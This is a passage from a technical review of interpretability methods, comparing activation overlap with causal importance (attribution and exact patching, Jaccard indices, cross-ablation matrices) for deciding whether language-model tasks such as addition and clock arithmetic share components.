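The two correlations differ because few heads have a large effect. Pearson's correlation depends mostly on heads far from the average, and the estimate is accurate for those. Spearman's weights every head's rank equally, and most heads have effects so close to zero that tiny errors reorder them. If 100 of the 5,120 heads had large effects that the estimate reproduced perfectly, but the order of the other 5,020 were completely scrambled, the Pearson correlation would be close to 1 and the Spearman correlation only about 0.06. The observed Spearman correlation of .60 therefore means that the estimate also captured some of the order among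 the minor heads.

An overlap between top sets depends on agreement at the top, which was good here but not perfect. Two sets of equal size that share 90% of their members have a Jaccard index of 0.82, so estimation errors alone can noticeably lower an overlap score.

Pinier and colleagues caution that a test on one model does not show that the method will be as accurate on others, and other results support this. On a task of completing a small program's documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores for connections explained only 27% of the variance in exact scores and were about twice as large as they should have been. On Qwen2-7B, Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.395 between attribution patching and exact patching of attention outputs. A developer therefore cannot assume that the figures from the 70-billion-parameter model will hold for addition and clock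 times.

Checking the estimates takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all units by their attribution patching estimates, then patching only the highest-ranked ones exactly. This identifies units that the estimate overrated but not important units that it missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining units. Comparing groups that contain a unit with groups that don't gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

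### From scores to an overlap

The most common way to compare two tasks is to take the k highest-scoring units for each and compute the Jaccard index of the two sets. Before comparing the sets, it is worth checking that each one matters to its own task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this by removing the set and comparing the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks.

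Hanna and colleagues use a stricter test, which leaves the set intact and corrupts everything else. If the logit difference is 3 on clean inputs, −1 on corrupted ones, and 2.4 with only the set intact, the set recovers (2.4 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 85% of the behaviour. They found that a set can share most of its components with a known circuit and still fail this test.

The overlap expected by chance rises with k. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* keeps the top 0.1% of neurons, for which the Jaccard index expected by chance is 0.0005. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tries values from 1% to 30%, and the index expected by chance at 30% is 0.18. As with activations, a fixed k selects the same number of units however many the task involves. It also discards how much each unit matters, so a head that accounts for half the effect on addition but barely makes the top k for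 clock times counts as shared, just as a head central to both tasks does.

Ranking coarse and fine units together can also distort the overlap. The model Qwen3-4B has 1,152 attention heads and 36 MLP blocks. An MLP block does more than a single head, so it tends to score higher. Suppose the top 10% for each task, or 119 components, consists of all 36 MLP blocks and 83 heads chosen at random. The two sets then share about 42 components, and the Jaccard index is 0.21, four times the chance value of 0.053, even though the tasks have nothing specific in common. Ranking heads and MLP blocks separately avoids this.

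To combine scores from many examples, a researcher can average each unit's score and rank the averages, or take the top units for each example and keep those that recur, for instance in at least half the examples. Like a high firing threshold for activations, the recurrence rule drops units that matter on only a few prompts. The loss is greatest for neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored neurons with EAP-IG and kept those that recurred in at least half the examples. These made up a median of only 3.9% of the top set for a single example. Comparing two tasks by their recurring neurons therefore leaves out most of the neurons that matter on a given prompt.

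The sign of a score also shows whether a unit helps or works against the right answer. Patching a helpful unit lowers the metric, and patching a harmful one raises it. Most researchers rank units by absolute value so that both kinds count. Hanna and colleagues note that selecting only helpful units would produce a circuit that performs better but omits units with large negative effects. Comparisons between tasks should keep the signs too, because a unit can help on one task and hurt on another. On "9 + 5 =", a unit that promotes 14 helps, but on "9 o'clock plus five hours", where the answer is 2, it may do harm. A comparison of absolute scores would count this unit as shared, even though training on clock times might well suppress it.

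Effects can also cancel within one task. If patching a unit changes the metric by +2 on half the prompts and by −2 on the other half, the average effect is 0. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the effect for each pair of prompts before averaging, which gives 2.

A rank correlation between the two tasks' scores uses every unit, so it does not require choosing k. But the order of thousands of negligible units can dominate the result. On Llama-3.1-70B, two ways of scoring the same task had a rank correlation of only .60, so a correlation of .50 between different tasks would be hard to interpret. Restricting the comparison to units in the top set of at least one task biases the correlation downward, because it leaves out units that are unimportant to both tasks and keeps those that are important to only one.

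A cross-ablation matrix is a more direct measure. The researcher removes the units selected for task A, tests the model on task B, and repeats this for every combination of tasks. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Accuracy lost on addition | Accuracy lost on clock times |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition's units removed** | 60 points | 50 points |
| **Clock times' units removed** | 10 points | 55 points |

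In this example, clock times depend heavily on the units for addition, but addition depends little on the units for clock times. A Jaccard index could not show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The matrix also gives each task's specificity, which is how much more the task is impaired by removing its own circuit than by removing another task's. The specificity is 60 − 10 = 50 points for addition and 55 − 50 = 5 points for clock times.

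The matrix does not show which units in a set caused the damage. Removing a large set can also break something basic, such as the ability to produce a number at all, which lowers performance on every task. The sets should therefore be equal in size, and the matrix should include a row for random sets of that size to show how much damage to expect from any removal. Errors in the method that selected the units also affect the matrix. The choice of method can change the matrix a lot, because EAP-IG and RelP can select quite different units for the same task.

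### What each method costs

The table counts the passes through the model for one task with 1,000 examples. The component and neuron counts are those of Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Passes per example | Total for 1,188 components | Total for 350,208 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 1 forward | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attribution patching or RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| EAP-IG with m = 5 | 2 forward, then 5 gradient steps of 1 forward and 1 backward each | 12,000 | 12,000 |
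| Exact patching or ablation | 1 forward for each unit | about 1.2 million | about 350 million |

The last row leaves out the one or two baseline runs per example, which hardly affect the total. Suppose a GPU handles 100 short prompts per second and a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Recording activations then takes 10 seconds, attribution patching 40 seconds and EAP-IG about three minutes. Exact patching takes a little over three hours for the components and about 40 days for the neurons.

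Exact patching is therefore practical for comparing heads and MLP blocks in a small model, especially with 100 examples instead of 1,000, and a developer has little reason to accept an estimate. For neurons, estimating first is the only realistic option. Patching the 500 highest-ranked neurons exactly afterwards would add 500,000 passes for 1,000 examples, which would take less than an hour and a half at the same speed.

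Scoring each token position separately makes the difference in compute between exact patching and attribution patching even larger. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching would need a run for each combination. Attribution patching already computes the separate values before adding them up, so it needs no extra runs.

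Computing gradients takes more memory than an ordinary forward pass, which can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs the activations from every layer. For the 350,208 neurons and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, at two bytes per number, the neuron activations alone take up about 0.7 gigabytes, and attribution patching needs them for both the clean and the corrupted input. Addition problems are only a few tokens long, so memory is a concern mainly with long prompts or with models that barely fit on the hardware. Pinier and colleagues froze the weights and computed gradients only for activations, which avoided storing a gradient for each of the 70 billion parameters.

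Writing the pairs of prompts may take more time than the computing. Both prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other, but "9 o'clock" and "10 o'clock" may split into tokens differently. Pairs for addition take almost no work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matches each problem with another from the same batch. Pairs are harder to write for tasks involving words. Hanna and colleagues had 190 examples for naming a capital's country. For naming a thing's category, they had 198 after removing those that GPT-2 small could not handle. Jafari and colleagues list free-form writing, for which there may be no obvious corrupted version, as a setting that still needs work. Zero ablation needs no pairs, which is one reason to use it despite its faults.

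Each task needs only one scoring run, and computing Jaccard indices from the results takes no further passes. A cross-ablation matrix needs a test for every ordered pair of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks doubles the scoring runs but roughly quadruples the cross-ablations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers 46 tasks, which means 46 scoring runs and 46 × 45 = 2,070 cross-ablations for each model. The researchers ran them all because attribution patching only approximates a neuron's causal role. With 200 test prompts for each cross-ablation, the number *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses, the 2,070 cross-ablations would take 414,000 passes. Addition and clock times alone need only two cross-ablations, or 400 passes, so the developer can run them whichever method produced the scores.

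## Why the two overlaps disagree, with a worked example

Two tasks can activate the same neurons and still depend on different ones, even if a researcher measures both overlaps without error. An example with four neurons shows how.

### Four neurons and two tasks

Suppose a model's score on a task, such as the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, is a weighted sum of four neurons' activations. A neuron's weight is the amount the score rises when the neuron's activation rises by 1, which is the gradient used in attribution patching. The weight can differ between tasks even though the neuron always writes in the same direction. That direction may increase the logit difference between 72 and 68 but not between 2 o'clock and 3 o'clock, or later layers may use it on sums but not on clock questions.

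| Neuron | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Weight on task A | Weight on task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| n2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| n3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| n4 | 0 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The tasks differ only in the weight of n2. On clean prompts, the score is 5 × 0.1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1.5) = 5.5 on task A and 2.5 on task B.

The two most active neurons are n1 and n2 on both tasks, so the activation overlap is 1. Counting every neuron with activation above zero would add n3 to both sets, and the overlap would still be 1.

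To compute the causal overlap, we need to know how altering each neuron changes the score. Patching n2 changes its activation from 3 to 0 and lowers the score on task A by 3 × 1 = 3. Patching n4 changes its activation from 0 to 2 and also lowers the score by 3, since 2 × (−1.5) = −3. Zero ablation instead sets each activation to 0, so it has no effect on n4, whose activation is already 0.

| Neuron | Drop from patching, A | Drop from patching, B | Drop from zero ablation, A | Drop from zero ablation, B |
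|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| n2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| n3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| n4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under patching, the two most important neurons are n2 and n4 on task A and n3 and n4 on task B. The sets share one of three distinct neurons, n4, so the Jaccard index is 1/3. Under zero ablation, the sets are n2 and n3 on task A and n1 and n3 on task B. The index is again 1/3, but the shared neuron is n3, because zero ablation misses n4. Two methods can therefore give the same overlap even when they identify different shared neurons.

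The fixed set size also affects the result. Under zero ablation, n1 enters task B's set with a drop of only 0.5 because no remaining neuron has a larger drop. If we instead count every neuron with a drop of at least 1, the index is 2/3 under patching and 1/2 under zero ablation.

Attribution patching would reproduce the patching results exactly, because the score is linear and no gradient can saturate. The causal overlap can also be higher than the activation overlap. If each task strongly activated two neurons of its own with weights near zero, and both tasks depended on n3 and n4, the activation overlap would be 0 and the causal overlap would be 1.

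### How activity and importance come apart

On task B, n2 is strongly active, but nothing that affects the answer uses its activation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports a similar case. A model's late layers represent the size of numbers in an orderly way, but the model does not use that representation to compare two numbers. Layer 5, where the representation is less orderly, does affect the comparison. Changing activations there along the direction that encodes size shifted the answer's probability by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as changing them along a random direction. The effect is small, but a researcher looking only at activations would probably have overlooked layer 5.

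The neuron n3 is weakly active but influential because its weight is large. The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. If a neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and its input otherwise, we can divide its incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply the vector it writes by ten without changing what the model computes. Its activation becomes ten times smaller, so the neuron may drop out of the top k, but ablating or patching it has the same effect as before. Ranking neurons by raw activation therefore partly reflects how training happened to scale them. Multiplying each activation by the length of the vector that the neuron writes removes this scaling problem.

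Neuron n4 matters because it stays silent, like the unit that fires only when a clock calculation passes twelve. Patching detects such a neuron only if the corrupted prompt makes it fire, and mean ablation detects it only if the average includes prompts on which it fires.

The four-neuron example has no backup units, because each neuron's effect in a linear sum is independent of the others. Suppose we add two neurons, n5 and n6, each with a weight of 1. Neuron n5 has an activation of 4, while n6 stays at 0 as long as n5 is active but rises to 4 if n5 falls to 0. Removing only n5 doesn't change the score because n6 replaces its contribution, and removing only n6 has no effect because it is already at 0. Removing both lowers the score by 4. Ablating one neuron at a time would miss both, so a causal overlap could leave out a neuron that two tasks rely on heavily.

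Real models do something similar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this for many individual heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete, so removing a head still had a small but noticeable effect on the logits.

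*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that this compensation is a response to damage. On the task of naming the person who received an object, the seven heads that fitted its account were all counterweights, which already oppose another part of the model when nothing has been removed. If a counterweight always cancels most of what a head adds, the head's net contribution is small, and the small drop after ablation reflects that correctly. If a dormant backup takes over when the head is removed, the head contributes a lot in the intact model, and the small drop understates its contribution. To look for backups, a researcher can remove the units already known to matter and then ablate the remaining ones again. A unit whose effect grows after the first removal may be a backup.

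A unit can also play different roles in two tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and measured how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. The changes rarely lay along a single direction and were most scattered for features involved in copying and rule-following. This would make sense if such a feature supports whichever word the prompt calls for.

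### The two measures share an ingredient

An attribution score is the difference between a unit's clean and corrupted activations, multiplied by the gradient. If the corrupted activation is 0, the score is the clean activation times the gradient. The two overlaps are therefore not independent, and a correlation between them over many pairs of tasks comes partly from how the score is defined.

In this example, each of 10,000 neurons has a gradient drawn at random between 0.1 and 1, independently for each task. The same 100 neurons have an activation difference of 20 on both tasks, and all the others have a difference of 1. Those 100 neurons score between 2 and 20, while no other neuron scores above 1. The top 1% is therefore the same set on both tasks, and the causal overlap is 1, even though the two tasks' gradients are unrelated.

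This overlap is real in that patching any of the 100 neurons would change both scores. But it comes entirely from the activations, so it adds no information to the activation overlap. To measure how much of an observed causal overlap comes from the activations, a developer can shuffle one task's gradients among the neurons of each layer, recompute the scores, and see how much overlap remains, which in this example would be all of it. In the four-neuron example, the activations were identical on both tasks, so the difference between the causal sets came entirely from the weights.

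### A test of activation rankings

It takes experiments to find out how often activity is a misleading guide to importance in real models. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of ranking a model's parts by removing parts and measuring the effect. Each part was a row of a weight matrix that computes one number in an attention or MLP block. They ranked all the rows in five open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens over which the model's prediction is spread, so lower is better.

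If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows are removed. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are attribution methods.

| Ranking by | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 10% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 18.3 | 98 | 653,000 |
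| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 71 | 219 | 830 | 611,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 8,689 | 140,000 | 715,000 |
| Size of weights | 91,800 | 2.2 million | 1.05 million | 21,800 |
| Random choice | 5,647 | 40,100 | 762,000 | 101 |

A model with a perplexity in the thousands no longer works, so differences between the largest values mean little. The lowest and highest 5% of the random ranking are both random sets, yet removing one gave a perplexity of 5,647 and removing the other gave 101, which gives an idea of the noise. Given this noise, removing the least active 5% of rows was about as harmful as removing random ones, whereas integrated gradients found 5% whose removal barely affected the model.

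Mean activation did as well as attribution for the top-ranked rows. Removing the most active 5% of rows damaged the model far more than removing either random set. Mean activation therefore failed mainly on the rows it ranked as unimportant, some of which must resemble n3. A set of highly active units probably includes important ones, but a unit's absence from that set is weak evidence that the model can do without it.

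Gemma-3-12B was the one clear exception. Removing its least active 10% of rows left the perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. This advantage disappeared at 15%, where removing the least active rows raised the perplexity to 680.

Eswar and colleagues also tested how repeatable the rankings were by comparing those from 8 and 128 text samples. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rank correlation was .994 for mean activation and .913 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Mean activation was more repeatable but less accurate, so a high overlap between two halves of a task's prompts shows that a measurement is stable but not that it is accurate.

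This experiment concerns general language modelling, so it cannot show whether activation finds the units that one task needs and another doesn't. A row that every kind of text needs will be both active and important on any two tasks.

### Units that respond to one kind of prompt

Several researchers have addressed that narrower question with a contrast localizer, a method from neuroscience that selects units by how differently they respond to two kinds of prompt. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selects the 1% of units whose activation magnitudes differ most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and finds that these units recur across types of agreement.

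In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested whether such units matter in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They looked for mathematics units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units involved in reasoning about other people's beliefs by comparing ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. They then zeroed the top 1% of units and tested the models on benchmarks for the same ability.

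Removing the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units hurt performance more than removing the most active. The least active units must still have had some nonzero activations, because zeroing them had an effect. On all three benchmarks about beliefs, removing the units selected for mathematics hurt performance more than removing those selected for beliefs. Ten stories of each kind are a small sample, and hard and easy sums may differ mostly in the length of their numbers, so the method might select better units if it used better prompts.

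Jamaa and colleagues also cite an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which removing units selected for their response to language significantly impaired linguistic tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers another explanation for the damage. Selecting units by activation difference tends to pick up the few neurons with extreme activations, and zeroing these breaks a model whether or not they have anything to do with language. This could also explain some of the damage Eswar and colleagues caused by removing the most active rows. Replacing the activations with their averages instead of zeros, and testing the model on an unrelated task, would help to distinguish this general damage from damage specific to the task.

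### Features that detect and features that write

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what SAE features respond to separately from what they make a model write. They first projected each feature's direction directly onto the vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens that scored highest.

A feature's input score is the fraction of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", strongly amplified the feature, and measured how likely the model became to write a token from the list. For the highest-ranked token on the list, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they computed

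P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is the rise in P caused by amplifying the feature.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text.

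Selecting features by output score also improved steering, which means amplifying a feature to change what a model writes. On a benchmark with 500 concepts, the best results were two to three times those that earlier researchers had reported for SAEs. Part of that gain came from differences in the test set-up, because Arad and colleagues beat the earlier results even without selection. In their own set-up, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

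A feature with a low output score can still be important. An early feature that detects "o'clock" could be essential to clock questions because later layers use it to select the right calculation, even if it doesn't favour any particular word. Patching the feature on a clock question would reveal its importance, but amplifying it on a neutral prompt would not. The split between the two kinds of feature may also help explain why almost any two tasks look alike in the early layers.

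A feature that affects the output may still not be needed for the right answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found SAE features in GPT-2 small that fired strongly for one name. Removing one lowered the logit difference in favour of that name by about 0.7. But the average logit difference was 3.73, and the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts with fifteen such features removed at once. Features that discriminated more sharply between names tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56, though a few features in one small model are not enough to establish a general rule.

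*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports a similar result for single neurons in the larger models it tested. Forcing the neuron most selective for a concept to a high value degraded the text without introducing the concept, whereas steering along a direction spread over many neurons did introduce it. The neurons were also less selective than they first appeared. In one representative model, their selectivity fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2 when the researchers measured it on examples they had not used to choose the neurons.

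### Heads that resemble human processing

Researchers can also select units by how well their outputs match human brain activity. Like activation, this measure describes a unit without intervening on it. Pinier and colleagues, who compared exact and attribution patching on sequences such as AAABAAA, also had recordings of electrical activity at the front of the scalp from people solving the same kind of puzzle. For every pair of the eight patterns, they measured how different the brain responses were and how different each attention head's outputs were. A head's brain score is the rank correlation between the two lists of differences.

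In 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the brain scores had almost no relation to the patching scores, with an average rank correlation of .017. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random heads. Removal by patching score lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, at 12.5% of heads. Removal by brain score lowered it by at most 12.8 points more, and only after 24.5% of heads were removed. Removing the heads with high brain scores was still worse than random removal in 15 of the 17 models, so those heads did contribute, but much less than the heads with high patching scores.

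One group of heads is active but has little causal importance. These heads attend to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is also where people tend to look. Removing the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose attention best matched this pattern lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. The symbol is the answer in five of the eight patterns, so someone inspecting the attention pattern would think that these heads were finding the answer. Heads with high patching scores attended to the same symbol, so the attention pattern alone could not distinguish the heads that mattered for accuracy.

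Pinier and colleagues point out that other heads may have compensated for the removed heads. The brain score also compares the pattern of a head's outputs rather than how active the head is, so the result is only indirect evidence about activation overlap.

### The dispute over selective units

Researchers were arguing about selective units in image classifiers well before these experiments. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined a unit's selectivity as

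selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average activation on the class of images that activates it most and m₂ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. They removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance suffered. Selectivity hardly predicted the damage in a network that classifies handwritten digits, where the rank correlation was 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

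Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops on the worst-affected class. The largest of 365 drops will look substantial partly by chance, but chance does not explain why removing a unit that responds to beds reduced accuracy so much on places with beds.

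The two results are compatible, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed the weak link between selectivity and overall accuracy. Their distinction matters for comparing tasks because a neuron that only clock questions need will look unimportant on a broad arithmetic test where clock questions are rare. Each task therefore needs its own importance scores.

Backup units complicate the argument further. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues also found no benefit from selectivity when they removed single units, but found a mild benefit when they removed many together. We would expect this if several units carry the same information.

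Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. In one network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. This is good evidence that a network can learn to classify images without highly selective units. But a network that has already learned to use such units, like the one a developer has when comparing addition with clock times, may still depend on them.

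Evidence from language models was also divided. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, and another in which removing a "sentiment neuron" had mixed effects. Later work on "skill neurons", whose activations predict the right label for a task, also found that disrupting them damages performance. Selective units are therefore reasonable candidates for an intervention, and removing them as a group is a fairer test than removing them one by one.

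## Checking whether shared important components mean a shared mechanism

Suppose the developer finds an attention head that matters for both addition and clock times. The tasks may share a mechanism, meaning that the head performs the same step of the same computation in each. But it could also be a head that almost every task needs, or it could do different work on each task, for example moving digits in addition and the word "o'clock" in clock times.

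### Names and colours

The best-known evidence that shared heads can mean a shared mechanism comes from GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 384 attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in this model. In indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a pen to" and should continue with "Ann". In Colored Objects, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. The texts look different, but both tasks require the model to pick one of several words it has read and copy it.

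The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change in one head reach only a chosen destination, such as the output or a particular later head. They worked backwards from the output to find which heads fed into which others. Keeping the top 2% of heads at each stage gave 32 heads across the two tasks, of which 25 were important for both, a Jaccard index of 0.78.

The shared heads also had the same roles. On both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word ("Ben" or "pencil") and later ones, called mover heads, copy a word to the output. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these two groups. On the names task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while on the colours task, other heads pass on which object the question is about.

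Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the missing step would work on the colours task. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours, and did the same to a "negative mover", a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

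The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers had to know the wrong colours to make the heads attend to them. Redirecting the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of the wrong answers. The ordinary mover heads, which the researchers had not altered, provide better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Movers respond to inhibition heads in the same way on the names task, so the connection between these heads works on both tasks, which a count of shared heads could not have shown.

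Merullo and colleagues also tested two control tasks, predicting a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. Only 17 to 25% of the components in these circuits also belonged to the names or colours circuits. That comparison makes the 78% look more exceptional than it is. About half of the components in the control circuits are MLP blocks, but the search on the names and colours tasks covered only attention heads, so no block could count as shared. Among heads alone, the names and colours circuits contain three or four of the nine heads for end years and four of the seven for capitals. The names and colours circuits share 25 of the 28 heads in the smaller circuit, which is still well above the controls.

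### Components that every task needs

The names and colours tasks were good candidates for a shared mechanism, since both involve copying. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures overlap between tasks with no obvious mechanism in common. Its six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The paper studies five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and defines each task's circuit as the components that rank in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

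For circuits found with EAP-IG, the average Jaccard index between two tasks was 0.56, about ten times the value expected for random sets of the same size. The tasks included ones as different as adding two numbers and answering a science question, so sharing important components does not imply that two tasks share a mechanism.

To test this, the researchers removed each circuit and measured the damage to every task. A task's specificity gap is the accuracy it loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. The gap averaged 0.7 points for component circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those found with RelP. Removing the science circuit therefore harmed addition about as much as removing the addition circuit did.

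In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks, half of the model's 28, and the other three are among its 672 attention heads. One of these heads sends 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern in heads that have no information to move. Another attends to whatever the prompt is about, such as the digits in an addition problem or the people in the names task. Such a head is useful for both tasks, but its importance doesn't show that the model does addition when it handles names.

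*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* reports a similar "MLP backbone" in Gemma 2 2B and four larger models. Every MLP block belonged to the circuit for every task, from subject-verb agreement to naming capitals.

Part of the overlap comes from ranking MLP blocks and attention heads together. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks and 208 heads, and its circuit for addition consists of 24 blocks and no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the tasks are. Removing 24 of the 26 blocks will also probably make the model fail at every task, which pushes the specificity gap towards zero. A random control set drawn from outside the circuit cannot contain the same number of blocks, because only two remain.

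The problem is milder in Llama-3.2-3B, where heads make up about half to three-quarters of each circuit. But those circuits still contain more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so the −0.6-point gap there may also partly reflect general damage. A fairer test would rank heads and blocks separately and remove far fewer blocks.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also divides each pair of circuits into the components they share and the components exclusive to each, and removes each group separately. To be included in this test, a component has to rank in the top 10% on every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as that task.

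Removing the components exclusive to addition, however, eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. These models therefore seem to have some components that are especially important for adding. It is more useful for the developer to know whether clock times need those components than how many components the two circuits share overall.

### Neurons that related tasks share

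The same experiments gave very different results for individual neurons. The specificity gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. Neuron circuits barely overlapped between most pairs of tasks, with Jaccard indices of at most 0.19. The exception was the easy and hard science questions, whose circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.35 to 0.56.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* examines more generally whether related tasks share neurons, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The paper sorts the tasks into four domains, based on which networks in the human brain are thought to handle them, and uses attribution patching to find the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains.

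They then intervened on one task's neurons and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The next table breaks the results down by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
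| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code, supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs, so the overall figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects that domain. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

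The size of the drops also depends on the intervention. The researchers used activation patching, which pushes the model towards a mistake. When they switched to mean ablation on one of the models, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Both were still larger than the drops in other domains, so the contrast between domains seems more reliable than the size of any one drop.

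Shared wording is another possible explanation, since seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks use the same template with two worked examples. The researchers tested this by comparing neuron overlap with prompt similarity. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their wording or meaning predicted. But the effect of domain was much weaker after correcting for similarity between whole sentences (coefficient 0.14) than after correcting for shared vocabulary (0.38), so some of the overlap probably reflects what the prompts are about.

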